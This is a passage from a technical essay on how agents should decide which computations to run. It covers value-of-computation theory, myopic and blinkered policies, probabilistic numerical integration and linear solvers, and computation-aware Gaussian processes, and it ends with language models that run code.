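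Sometimes such an algorithm exists. Dudík and colleagues point out that if a fast program solves the optimisation problem for a fixed record, their method turns it into a fast learner. A good heuristic may also be enough. If its choice is always within $\epsilon$ of the best total reward on the combined record, the regret grows by at most about $\epsilon$ per round. The agent's envelope could then run the optimiser like any other program, and the core would only have to generate the invented rounds and act on the result.

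Angluin's teacher is an oracle too, even for membership queries. Three million queries, the limit for an automaton with 100 states, would take about 35 days of computing if each run took a second, and 342 years if each took an hour. A program may also fail to finish in the time the envelope allows, which leaves a blank in the learner's table. Angluin's algorithm has no rule for blanks, because its teacher always answers. If the agent guesses the missing entry, it may separate two strings that lead to the same state or merge two that lead to different states.

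An agent can sometimes avoid a slow run by choosing a different query. A short ending may distinguish two states as well as a long one, and the program may run much faster on the shorter string. Angluin's bound counts each run as one query, however long it takes, so an agent that wants to save time also has to consider each query's running time.

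## Which computations are worth their cost?

An agent that queries a computer has to decide whether each run is worth the time it takes. The person considering the ticket on pi faces a simple version of this choice. Buying at once gains 50 cents on average, because the ticket costs $1 and is worth $1.50. If the person first spends an hour computing the digit, there is one chance in ten that it is a 7 and the ticket makes a profit of $14. Otherwise the person doesn't buy the ticket. This raises the average gain to $1.40, so the computation is worth running if the hour costs the person less than 90 cents.

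Savage, who first raised the problem about remote digits of pi, doubted that probability theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a draft in which he suspected that trying would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it. I. J. Good was more optimistic. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his 1971 definition of "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality, the ordinary kind, ignores them.

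### The value of a computation

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general theory of how to choose computations. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it runs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved.

Suppose option A is worth 0.5 for certain, while option B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Without further information, the agent should choose A and get 0.5. If a program can reveal what B is worth, the agent can choose B when it is worth 1 and A when it isn't, for an average of

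$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0.5=0.7 .$$

The agent should therefore run the program if it costs less than 0.2. The program has value only because its result might change the agent's choice. If A were certain to be worth 1, the program would be useless, however uncertain the agent was about B.

An agent shouldn't simply run the program it expects to learn the most from. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that this rule can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent must guess the outputs of two programs. The first is equally likely to return 0 or 1, and the agent loses 0.02 if it guesses wrong. The second has a 10% chance of returning 1 and returns 0 otherwise, but the agent loses 1 if it guesses wrong. Running the first program provides more information on average (1 bit versus 0.47), but it reduces the agent's expected loss by only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the second.

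### Looking one computation ahead

To find the full value of a computation, the agent has to consider everything it might compute afterwards. A common shortcut is the myopic rule, which evaluates each computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it.

An agent following this rule can miss computations that are useful only together. Suppose B is worth 1 if two programs return the same bit and 0 otherwise. Each program is equally likely to return 0 or 1, and the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that they agree. Running a program reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05. After running either program alone, the agent would still give B a 40% chance and choose A, so under the myopic rule it runs neither and gets 0.5. If it ran both, it would know what B was worth and get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average.

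It can take several results to change an agent's choice. Suppose A is worth 0.7, and B is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent initially considers every success rate for B equally likely. By Laplace's rule, one successful simulation raises B's expected worth from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still less than 0.7. A second success raises it to 3/4, so the agent switches to B. A myopic agent considers only what the next simulation could change, so it never runs the first one, however little computation it takes.

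Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues computing. A myopic agent may therefore act too soon, but it never keeps computing when it should act.

### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues treat deliberation as a decision problem of its own, the metalevel decision process. Its states are the agent's possible beliefs, and its actions are the available computations and "stop". Each computation costs $c$, and stopping pays the expected worth of the option that then looks best. If $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected worth of option $i$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state after running computation $E$, the highest value the agent can achieve is

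$$V(s)=\max\Big\{\max_i\mu_i(s),\ \max_E\big(-c+\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,E]\big)\Big\}.$$

We can solve the example with two programs by working backwards. After the first result, running the second program gives 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. Running the first program is therefore worth 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6, which is better than stopping at 0.5.

On average, the optimal policy runs at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the first example with A and B, perfect information is worth 0.2, so if each computation costs 0.01, the agent should run no more than 20 on average. But a particular decision may take many more. Suppose A succeeds half the time, and B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. At a suitably low cost, the optimal policy keeps simulating B until its successes and failures differ by two. Successes and failures may keep cancelling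 out, so the number of simulations has no fixed limit. The agent can end up spending more than the decision was worth, even though each simulation was justified at the time.

Some problems have a fixed limit on how many simulations are worth running. If one option has a known value and the agent initially considers every success rate for the other equally likely, the optimal policy runs at most $1/(4c)-3$ simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each simulation. For $c = 0.001$, the limit is 247.

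### Simulations and slot machines

A Go program that uses Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many games from the current position. A popular version called UCT uses a rule designed for bandit problems to choose which moves to simulate. The rule favours moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for those the program has rarely tried.

Hay and colleagues argue that bandit rules, such as the one UCT uses, are the wrong kind of rule for choosing simulations. Pulling a bad lever in a bandit problem loses real reward, but a simulated defeat is no worse than a simulated victory, so UCT is too reluctant to investigate moves that look bad. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop simulating and make a move, which a Go program eventually has to do.

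In a standard kind of bandit problem, one can score each lever using only its own record and always pull the lever with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that this doesn't work for computations. Suppose option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known worth. Each value of the first two is equally likely, and running a program to check either one costs 0.2. If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should check option 1 first, which yields an average of 1.05 after costs, compared with 1.01 for checking option 2 first. If option 3 is worth 1, it should check option 2 first, which yields 1.20, compared with 1.14 for checking option 1 first. The best program to run can therefore depend on the worth of an option that neither program checks.

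Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy to improve on the myopic rule. For each option, an agent following this policy considers any number of further computations about that option, but assumes it will run none about the others. It would find the two programs in the earlier example, because both are about B. In tests with 25 options, the policy did better than both the myopic rule and a bandit rule after the cost of the simulations was subtracted.

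One Go program estimated an upper limit on how much additional simulations could improve its choice of the next move. It used these estimates to choose which move to simulate, and used the search algorithm UCT deeper in the tree. It also stopped early when further simulation seemed useless, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against UCT. The advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations.

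Tuisov derives UCT from the value of computation through a series of approximations. The first is to ignore later computations. The next is to judge each simulation by its effect on the nearest choice in the tree, not on the move that the program will make. The last is to replace the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move. UCT can therefore work well even though it leaves out much of what makes a simulation valuable, such as how much better one move is than another.

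### The regress objection

Choosing a computation also takes computation, and Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that choosing well can be very hard. One of their examples is a robot that can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, or not dig at all. With five units of time for tests, it should test for silver first, which takes three. It should use the remaining two to test for gold if it finds silver, and for copper if it doesn't. This is easy to work out for three sites, but in general it is NP-hard to decide which option to test first, even if each option needs at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. If the agent instead chooses tests to find out what state the world is in, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

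Dividing a fixed amount of time optimally among several problems is NP-complete, even if the agent knows exactly how much each hour would improve each solution. The problem becomes easy if every additional hour brings less improvement than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they make no progress while setting up. According to *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024), it is also NP-hard to schedule several searches to maximise the chance that one of them finds a plan before its deadline.

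*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes a class of planning problems in which the agent can compute, in polynomial time, how long to plan. That computation still adds appreciably to the work of planning, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan. Choosing a good division also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on that choice, and so on without end.

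One reply is to use a rule that takes little computation and accept that it isn't optimal. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the myopic assumption "untenable in general". But their Othello program, which relied on this assumption, soundly beat a standard search program that used the same method of evaluating positions, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

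### Learning which computations to run

Another reply is to do most of the work in advance. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, train a rule for choosing computations that is cheap to use afterwards. If more computing never makes the expected decision worse, a computation's value before costs lies between the myopic estimate and the value of perfect information. Their method therefore scores a computation $c$ in belief state $b$ by

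$$w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1(c,b)+w_2\,\mathrm{VPI}(b)+w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}(c,b)-w_4\,\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

$\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the expected improvement if the agent stops after this computation. $\mathrm{VPI}$ is the value of knowing everything, and $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the value of knowing everything relevant to this computation. The first three weights add up to 1, and training adjusts all four to maximise reward after costs.

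When B depends on two programs agreeing, the myopic estimate for either program is 0, but perfect information is worth 0.2. If the method gives half its weight to the myopic estimate and sets $w_4$ to 1, the first program scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The agent runs it and then the second, which scores 0.15.

In a test with two to five options, the optimal policy earned 0.6596 after costs, the blinkered policy 0.6559, the learned rule 0.6535 and the myopic rule 0.60. On planning problems, where one fact can affect many plans, the learned rule earned 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for an extended version of the blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic rule.

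Callaway and colleagues also tested whether choosing computations is worth the time it takes. In a simulated emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. Simulating the weather for one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while the learned rule chooses which city to simulate in a few milliseconds. Even if each choice took 3.6 seconds, the manager would have time for at most one fewer simulation. The rule led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

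These figures exclude training time, and training is worthwhile only if the agent uses the rule often enough. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how each computation will change its beliefs. A metacognitive agent doesn't start with such a model, because it has to learn how programs behave.

### Counting all the time

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by asking for the best program instead of the best computations for each decision. An agent is "bounded optimal" if no other program that runs on its machine would do better in its environment. This counts all the time the program takes, including the time it takes to decide what to compute. Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. That program may use a crude rule for choosing computations, because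 a more careful rule would take too long.

Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with an automated mail sorter. In general, finding the best program may take far more computing than the machine can do. Kosoy's optimal estimators have a similar problem, since they are fast only once someone has found the right advice string.

### Recent work with neural networks

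Recent systems learn to decide how much to compute. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts the consequences of possible actions and can revise each prediction up to four times. It makes another revision if it predicts a large enough improvement. In principle, the value of a revision is its effect on the final plan, but the network learns from how much each revision reduces its prediction error. It could therefore overvalue a revision that makes no difference to the plan.

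Language models face similar choices about how long to reason and when to call a tool. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that explicitly decides what work to do next, using three leading models on four benchmarks. At the main budget settings, it outperformed the corresponding agents without this step in every comparison. But *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that the number of points each question is worth only weakly affects how reasoning models divide a shared budget among questions.

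Language models may also violate the theory's assumption that, apart from its cost, a computation can't make the decision worse in expectation. The usual argument for this assumption is that the agent can always ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) shows that this argument fails for language-model agents, and that greater uncertainty predicts a larger benefit from computation in some situations and a smaller one in others. Which pattern prevails in an environment can depend on the model, so "think longer when unsure" may be good advice for only some models.

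### Value of computation or regret?

The value of computation can help with a single decision, such as whether the buyer of the ticket on pi should wait an hour for the digit. A regret bound concerns only long-run performance, and there may be no such bound in an environment with traps. The value of computation can still guide an agent there, such as a robot near a cliff deciding whether another simulation is worth a minute's delay.

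However, the calculation depends on the agent's beliefs about programs it hasn't run. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B every day. A is always worth 0.5, and the agent can give up 0.05 to run a program that reveals what B is worth that day. The agent is convinced that B is worth 1 on 5% of days and 0 on the rest, so it expects to gain only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 from the program's answer and doesn't run it. If B is actually worth 1 on 80% of days, running the program every day would earn an average of 0.85 after subtracting the 0.05. But the agent keeps choosing A and never discovers its mistake. An agent with a learning guarantee that covers both the 5% and 80% rates would have to find out which one was true.

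A Bayesian agent that was unsure how often B is worth 1 might also run the program on the first few days, because the results would improve its later choices. To recognize this benefit, it has to consider the program's value over all future decisions, not just today's. Tuisov's theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent finishes computing before it acts. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) studies agents that choose computations while playing a bandit game. Most earlier work used approximations or very small problems, and this paper extends exact methods to larger ones.

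The kind of regret bound Kosoy wants for metacognitive agents would compare the agent with the best policy for choosing both actions and queries. If the cost of queries counts against reward, as in the game where the agent reads it on an electricity meter, low regret requires choosing queries well. The agent could start with poor estimates of each query's value, as long as its hypothesis class contained the relevant facts. The bound could also resolve the regress objection if it held for a core with fixed computing time per step, since that time would include choosing queries.

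## What does a numerical method learn from each evaluation?

To decide whether another computation is worth running, an agent has to estimate how much it would learn from the result. For some numerical problems, such as finding the area under a curve, an exact formula gives this amount. The formula comes from probabilistic numerics, a field that formally treats each evaluation of a function as an observation. A probabilistic numerical method returns a probability distribution over the unknown answer instead of a single number.

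Henri Poincaré took this view in a book of 1896. To find a function's probable value at one point from its known values at a few others, he gave the coefficients of a power series independent normal distributions. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the modern field to Al'bert Sul'din and Mike Larkin. In 1959 Sul'din, in Kazan, worked out which integration rule has the smallest average squared error if the function is a random path. In 1972 Larkin, in Canada, proposed returning a whole distribution over the integral. Persi Diaconis repeated Sul'din's result in 1988 and asked which other classical methods one could derive in the same way. Anthony O'Hagan and others rediscovered parts of Larkin's work from 1991 onwards. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) then called for numerical routines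 that report their uncertainty in a form other routines can use.

### A definition

Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, define such a method formally. Let $x$ be an unknown object, usually a function, and let $Q(x)$ be the quantity of interest, such as its integral. An "information operator" $A$ specifies what the computer evaluates, for example $A(x)=(x(t_1),\dots,x(t_n))$. A "belief update operator" $B$ takes an initial distribution $\mu$ over $x$ and the results $a=A(x)$, and returns a distribution over $Q(x)$. The method is Bayesian if

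$$B(\mu,a)=Q_{\#}\,\mu^{a},$$

where $\mu^a$ is the distribution $\mu$ conditioned on the results, and $Q_\#$ turns a distribution over functions into the corresponding distribution over integrals. A classical method also fits the definition, as a special case that ignores $\mu$ and puts all the probability on one answer.

Because evaluations have no measurement error, the functions that agree with them exactly usually have probability zero under the prior, so the ordinary form of Bayes' theorem would divide by zero. Cockayne and colleagues instead use disintegration, a more general way of conditioning that works under mild assumptions and gives an essentially unique result.

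Cockayne and colleagues say the distribution over $x$ represents someone's ignorance about a fixed object, in answer to critics who object that $x$ isn't random. The functions in the prior resemble the counterpossible worlds in Kosoy's theory, since each evaluation rules out those inconsistent with its result.

### The area under a curve

Suppose an agent wants the integral of a function $f$ from 0 to 1. It knows that $f(0)=0$ and can evaluate $f$ at any point. Its prior is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over an interval of length $g$ has mean zero and variance $g$, and is independent of the changes over non-overlapping intervals.

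Once the agent has evaluated $f$ at both ends of a gap, its best guess in between is a straight line. Adding up the areas under these lines gives the trapezoid rule, which students usually learn without any probability. The path may still wander away from the line. If $s$ and $t$ are distances from the left end of a gap of length $g$, the covariance between the path's values at these two points is $\min(s,t)-st/g$. Integrating this over the gap gives the variance of the area:

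$$\int_0^g\!\!\int_0^g\Big(\min(s,t)-\frac{st}{g}\Big)\,ds\,dt=\frac{g^3}{3}-\frac{g^3}{4}=\frac{g^3}{12}.$$

The gaps are independent, so their variances add up. With $1/h$ gaps of equal length $h$, the total variance is

$$\frac1h\cdot\frac{h^3}{12}=\frac{h^2}{12}.$$

Before any evaluation, the standard deviation of the integral is 0.58. Evaluating $f$ at 1 lowers it to 0.29, ten equally spaced evaluations lower it to 0.029, and a hundred lower it to 0.0029. The agent can calculate these figures in advance, because the formula contains the spacing but not the values of $f$, so it can work out the value of each further computation before running it. It can also look for better places to evaluate. Cockayne and colleagues give the best positions for this prior, which for ten evaluations are 2/21, 4/21 and so on up to 20/21, but these lower the standard deviation only slightly compared with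 equal spacing, from 0.0289 to 0.0275.

Now suppose $f(x)=x^2$. With ten evaluations, the trapezoid rule gives 0.335. The correct answer is 1/3, so the error is 0.0017. The agent's standard deviation is 0.029, about 17 times the error. With a hundred evaluations, the standard deviation is 173 times the error, so the agent has learned far more than its standard deviation indicates.

The standard deviation is much larger than the actual error because of the prior. Brownian paths are jagged at every scale and can move far between two evaluations, whereas $x^2$ is smooth and stays close to the straight line between them. An agent that needs a standard deviation of 0.001 will make 289 evaluations, although 13 are enough to bring the actual error down to 0.001. If each evaluation takes an hour, the agent wastes eleven and a half days.

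### Calibration and the wrong prior

A method is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches its errors. For example, a calibrated method's 95% intervals contain the right answer 95% of the time. The trapezoid rule with a Brownian prior is calibrated for functions drawn from that prior. But $x^2$ has probability zero under the prior, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The same prior can also make the agent overconfident. For $f(x)=100x^2$, the error with ten evaluations is 0.17, but the standard deviation is still 0.029. The agent can correct this by estimating the function's scale from how much the values change between evaluations. Oates and Sullivan discuss this approach, called empirical Bayes, which uses the same evaluations to adjust the prior and estimate the integral. The standard deviation then becomes 1.05 for $100x^2$ and 0.0105 for $x^2$. In both cases it is about six times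 the error, so the agent is no longer overconfident about $100x^2$, but it still assumes that both functions are rougher than they are.

An agent cannot detect some mistakes from its data. The function $\sin^2(10\pi x)$ is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so the agent's ten evaluations all return zero and it estimates an integral of zero, when the correct answer is 0.5. An agent that also estimates the scale from these data will report a standard deviation of zero.

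Hennig and colleagues compared two priors for estimating the integral of a smooth function, $\exp(-\sin^2(3x)-x^2)$. A computer can evaluate this function in nanoseconds, but its integral has no simple formula. With a prior similar to Brownian motion, the standard deviation shrank more slowly than the actual error as the number of evaluations grew. With a prior that strongly favours smooth functions, the estimate converged much faster and the standard deviation matched the error better. They then repeated the experiment with a jagged function drawn from the Brownian-like prior, and found that this prior was perfectly calibrated and the smoother one was strongly overconfident.

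A numerical method learns faster when it assumes a smoother function, but only if the assumption is right. With a Brownian prior, the typical error after $n$ evaluations is proportional to $1/n$. If the function's $s$-th derivative is Brownian instead, Cockayne and colleagues report a rate of essentially $n^{-(s+1)}$. For $s=1$, ten times as many evaluations make the typical error about a hundred times smaller.

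These rates are averages over functions drawn from the prior. Theorems also show that Bayesian integration converges to the right answer for an individual function if both the function and the prior are smooth enough. An estimate can converge even when the prior is wrong. The trapezoid rule, for example, converges for every continuous function, but the standard deviation derived from a wrong prior can be off by any factor. An agent that doubts its prior could use a credal set of priors with different scales and degrees of smoothness.

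### Should the next evaluation depend on the last one?

With a fixed Brownian prior, the agent gains nothing by waiting for one result before choosing where to evaluate next, since the results don't affect its standard deviation. Information-based complexity, the study of how small an error one can guarantee with a limited number of evaluations, has a similar classical result. For linear problems, which include integration, methods that adapt to earlier results have no smaller worst-case error than methods that choose all their points in advance. Oates and Sullivan cite Henryk Woźniakowski's 1985 account of this result.

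For example, suppose an agent must estimate the integral of $f$ from 0 to 1 using ten evaluations, knowing only that $f$ never rises or falls more steeply than a slope of 1. If every evaluation returns zero, even an agent that adapts to the answers ends up with one particular list of ten points. The function could be zero everywhere, but it could also be a row of tents that touch zero only at those points, or the same row upside down. However the agent spaces its points, the area of the tents is at least 0.025, so its estimate is wrong by at least this much for one of the two rows. An agent that averages $f$ at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 is never wrong by more than 0.025, and it can choose these points before it starts.

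The password game has the same structure. Every failed attempt gets the same answer, so the agent might as well write down its list of guesses beforehand.

Adaptation can help a great deal with nonlinear problems. Suppose a function increases from a negative value at 0 to a positive value at 1, and the agent needs to find where it crosses zero. Ten evaluations at fixed, equally spaced points narrow the location to an interval of length 1/11. If the agent instead evaluates the middle of the remaining interval each time and keeps the half that contains the crossing, ten evaluations narrow it to an interval of length 1/1024.

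Even for integrals, the theorem concerns only the worst case. If a function is flat over most of its range and changes rapidly in one small region, an agent that notices this can concentrate its evaluations there. It also has to look at the results to stop as soon as they seem accurate enough. According to Oates and Sullivan, the field's most successful product is an adaptive method, Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest or lowest point of a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Commercial software includes it, and DeepMind used it to tune its Go program AlphaGo. But the formal definition of a probabilistic numerical method doesn't cover adaptive methods, and Oates and Sullivan expected that extending it to them would take substantial work.

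### Solving equations one combination at a time

Many large calculations require solving a system of linear equations, $Ax^*=b$, where $A$ is a known matrix, $b$ is a known list of numbers and $x^*$ is the unknown solution. Solving $d$ equations with a standard exact method takes time proportional to $d^3$, so twice as many equations take eight times as long. A probabilistic linear solver can stop early and report how uncertain it still is. It starts with a normal distribution over the solution. At each step it chooses a list of weights $s_i$, combines the equations using those weights, and treats the result,

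$$s_i^{\top}A\,x^*=s_i^{\top}b,$$

as an exact observation of $x^*$.

For example, the equations $2u+v=3$ and $u+2v=3$ have the solution $u=v=1$. Suppose the solver starts with independent normal distributions for $u$ and $v$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first equation restricts the joint distribution to the line $2u+v=3$. The new mean is the point on this line closest to the origin, $u=1.2$ and $v=0.6$, which is 0.45 away from the true solution. The standard deviation along the line is still 1. The second equation removes this remaining uncertainty.

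When there are many equations, the choice of weights determines how quickly the solver approaches the solution. The conjugate gradient method, which is standard and non-probabilistic, chooses its directions so that each step reduces the remaining error without undoing earlier progress. BayesCG, a probabilistic solver, uses the same directions. If its initial covariance is the inverse of $A$, its best guess after each step is the same as the conjugate gradient answer.

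*Affine Tracing* (Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2026) calls BayesCG a misnomer because the method's uncertainty doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The solver computes its search directions from $b$, which equals $Ax^*$, so the directions depend on the solution, but the update treats them as fixed in advance. The solver therefore benefits from information that its uncertainty calculation omits, and its distributions are typically much too wide.

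One can get correct uncertainty by starting from a simpler kind of method. Suppose each step of some method halves the distance between the current guess and the solution, wherever the guess is. If the initial error has a standard deviation of 1, then after three steps it has a standard deviation of 1/8, and the solver can report that figure. More generally, if each step replaces a guess $x$ with $Gx+f$ for a fixed matrix $G$ and vector $f$, the covariance changes from $\Sigma$ to

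$$G\,\Sigma\,G^{\top}.$$

Hegde and colleagues prove that every method of this type is calibrated if the true solution is a draw from the initial distribution and the method's steps leave that solution unchanged. The matrix may differ between steps. They also show that this type includes solvers that apply Bayes' rule correctly to normal distributions. It excludes conjugate gradients, whose steps depend nonlinearly on the solution. Users have therefore had to choose between BayesCG, which converges quickly, and calibrated methods, which were slow until recently.

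### Uncertainty from missing computation

These solvers are useful in Gaussian process regression, which predicts the values of a function, such as the temperature at a place without a thermometer, from noisy measurements. A Gaussian process, such as Brownian motion, is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. An exact prediction from $n$ measurements requires solving $n$ equations, which is usually impractical for very large datasets. Most approximations don't account for the error they introduce.

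Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, include this error in the prediction. Let $k(x,x)$ be the prior variance at the place $x$, let $k_x$ be the list of covariances between $x$ and the measurements, and let $\hat K$ be the covariance matrix of the measurements, including noise. After $i$ steps, the solver has an approximation $C_i$ to the inverse of $\hat K$. The total variance is then

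$$k_i(x,x)=\underbrace{k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}\hat K^{-1}k_x}_{\text{missing data}}+\underbrace{k_x^{\top}(\hat K^{-1}-C_i)k_x}_{\text{missing computation}}=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}C_i\,k_x .$$

Both parts of the agent's uncertainty contain the inverse of $\hat K$, which takes too much computation to find, but the inverse cancels in their sum. The agent can therefore calculate its total uncertainty with little computation, although it can't feasibly calculate how much comes from each source.

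Suppose the temperature in a harbour has a prior variance of 1, and two accurate thermometers elsewhere give uncorrelated readings, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the harbour temperature. Processing both readings would reduce the harbour temperature's variance to $1-0.36-0.36=0.28$. An agent that has processed only one reports a variance of 0.64. Of this, 0.28 comes from missing data, and the other 0.36 would disappear if the agent processed the second reading.

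The main theorem gives this variance a meaning that doesn't depend on averages. Let $\|g\|$ be a standard measure of how large and rough a function $g$ is relative to the prior, let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance, and let $\mu_i(x)$ be the prediction after $i$ steps. At any place where there was no measurement,

$$|g(x)-\mu_i(x)|\;\le\;\|g\|\sqrt{k_i(x,x)+\sigma^2}.$$

The bound is tight, meaning no smaller multiple of $\|g\|$ would work for every function. In the harbour example there is no noise and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so the prediction is off by at most 0.8 if $\|g\|=1$, or 2.4 if $\|g\|=3$. The agent can calculate the square root but usually doesn't know $\|g\|$. If the function is too rough for the prior, $\|g\|$ is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound on the error.

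Wenger and colleagues also prove that the prediction reaches the exact Gaussian process prediction in at most $n$ steps if the steps are linearly independent. If the solver uses conjugate gradients, the error in its solution after $i$ steps, as a fraction of the solution's size, is at most

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^{i},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat K$. If $\kappa$ is 100, twenty steps are enough to reduce the error to 4%. If $\kappa$ is 10,000, this takes about two hundred steps. Finding $\kappa$ can take more computation than the agent can afford, so it may not be able to use this formula to decide when to stop.

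In tests on datasets of up to 57,247 points, the version with conjugate gradients made the same predictions as a standard program with half the computation, and its uncertainty estimates were about as good. Another version was more accurate than SVGP, a popular approximation that summarises the data by a small set of reference points, when both used the same reference points. It was slower than SVGP, because its running time grows with the square of the number of measurements.

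*Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to linear growth by using only one block of the measurements in each step. The program trained on 1.8 million points in about four and a half hours on a single graphics processor. SVGP took just over five hours and was about equally accurate, but the share of test points inside its 95% intervals was further from 95%. On a road dataset with 391,387 points, the new method's typical error was 0.159 and SVGP's was 0.277, in about the same time.

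The computation-aware variance is never smaller than that of the exact Gaussian process. This guarantee applies only if the prior's settings are fixed, but in practice the program chooses them using the same data. If the prior is wrong, the exact Gaussian process may itself be overconfident.

Overstating uncertainty is also a problem. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, a calibrated linear solver leads to calibrated predictions. The paper tests calibration on 1,000 functions drawn from the prior, stopping each solver after five steps. If a method is calibrated, the true value is equally likely to fall in any tenth of the predicted distribution. The results for Gauss–Seidel, an old iterative method of the calibrated type, were consistent with this (p = 0.67). With conjugate gradients, the true values fell too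 often near the middle (p = 0.008), because the predicted distributions were too wide. Gauss–Seidel was also more accurate at first, but conjugate gradients became more accurate after more steps.

*Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering and Smoothing* (2024) extends the approach to Kalman filters, which track quantities that change over time, such as a ship's position. *Affine Tracing* extends it with a program that automatically converts ordinary code for a suitable iterative method into a probabilistic version. Hegde and colleagues used the program on multigrid, a fast method that alternates between coarse and fine grids, and tested the result on 36,450 points of global temperature data. The error at first fell much faster than with Gauss–Seidel or conjugate gradients, but it then stopped falling, and conjugate gradients reached a similar accuracy by the end of the test.

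Sometimes the agent can avoid the approximation. *gp2Scale* (2025) describes exact Gaussian processes on 10 million data points. The method uses priors in which many pairs of points can have a covariance of exactly zero, so most entries of the matrix are zero and the computer can skip them. This works only if the data have such a structure, in which case the agent has no computational error to estimate.

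### Is the distribution worth computing?

Updating a distribution takes time that the agent could spend on more evaluations. With a general Gaussian prior, updating on a thousand evaluations takes about a third of a billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. That time is negligible if each evaluation takes an hour. But if each evaluation takes a few nanoseconds, the agent could make millions more in the same time and get a much better estimate from a simple rule.

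Numerical analysts ask why one shouldn't just keep evaluating until a standard error estimate is small enough. Oates and Sullivan accept this approach for easy problems. They think probabilistic methods are for problems where reaching an accurate answer takes more computation than measuring the uncertainty of a rough one, or where there is at least an interesting tradeoff between computation and accuracy.

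A distribution is also useful when one calculation feeds into another. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) lists this among the benefits claimed by the field's proponents. Suppose a forecast is the sum of two numerical results with independent errors, whose standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.05. The forecast has a standard deviation of 0.21. Halving the first error would reduce this to 0.11, and halving the second only to 0.20, so the agent should work on the first calculation. But if the first standard deviation is 17 times too large, as it was for $x^2$, the actual error is only about 0.012 and the agent should work on the second. Poor calibration can therefore lead an agent to run the wrong programs even when its estimates are all accurate.

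These theorems guarantee that the error shrinks at a known rate for every function in a class, which is the sort of guarantee learning theorists want. Their most serious limitation for an agent that queries arbitrary programs is that each theorem concerns one function or system of equations at a time and relies on known connections between evaluations. A tide program's output for noon helps a lot in predicting its output for one o'clock. But if a program returns one bit of a function designed to look random, a thousand outputs may not help predict the next.

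The theorems also don't cover discoveries such as the one in Kosoy's example, where an agent finds that a long, fast program always gives the same output as a short, slow one. A Gaussian prior can express a correlation between two programs, but in probabilistic numerics a person chooses the prior and so decides which evaluations are informative about which others. A metacognitive agent would have to learn much of this itself.

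## What has been proved about language models that can run code?

A language model with a code interpreter learns from data which programs to run, and nobody has to give it a prior over their outputs. The model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. It uses all the text so far, called its context, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The model can write a program between special markers. The interpreter then runs the program and adds the output to the context, and the model continues writing. Suppose the ticket on pi pays if the thousandth decimal is a 7. The model could write a few lines of code to calculate that digit, read the output, 9, and advise the buyer against the ticket.

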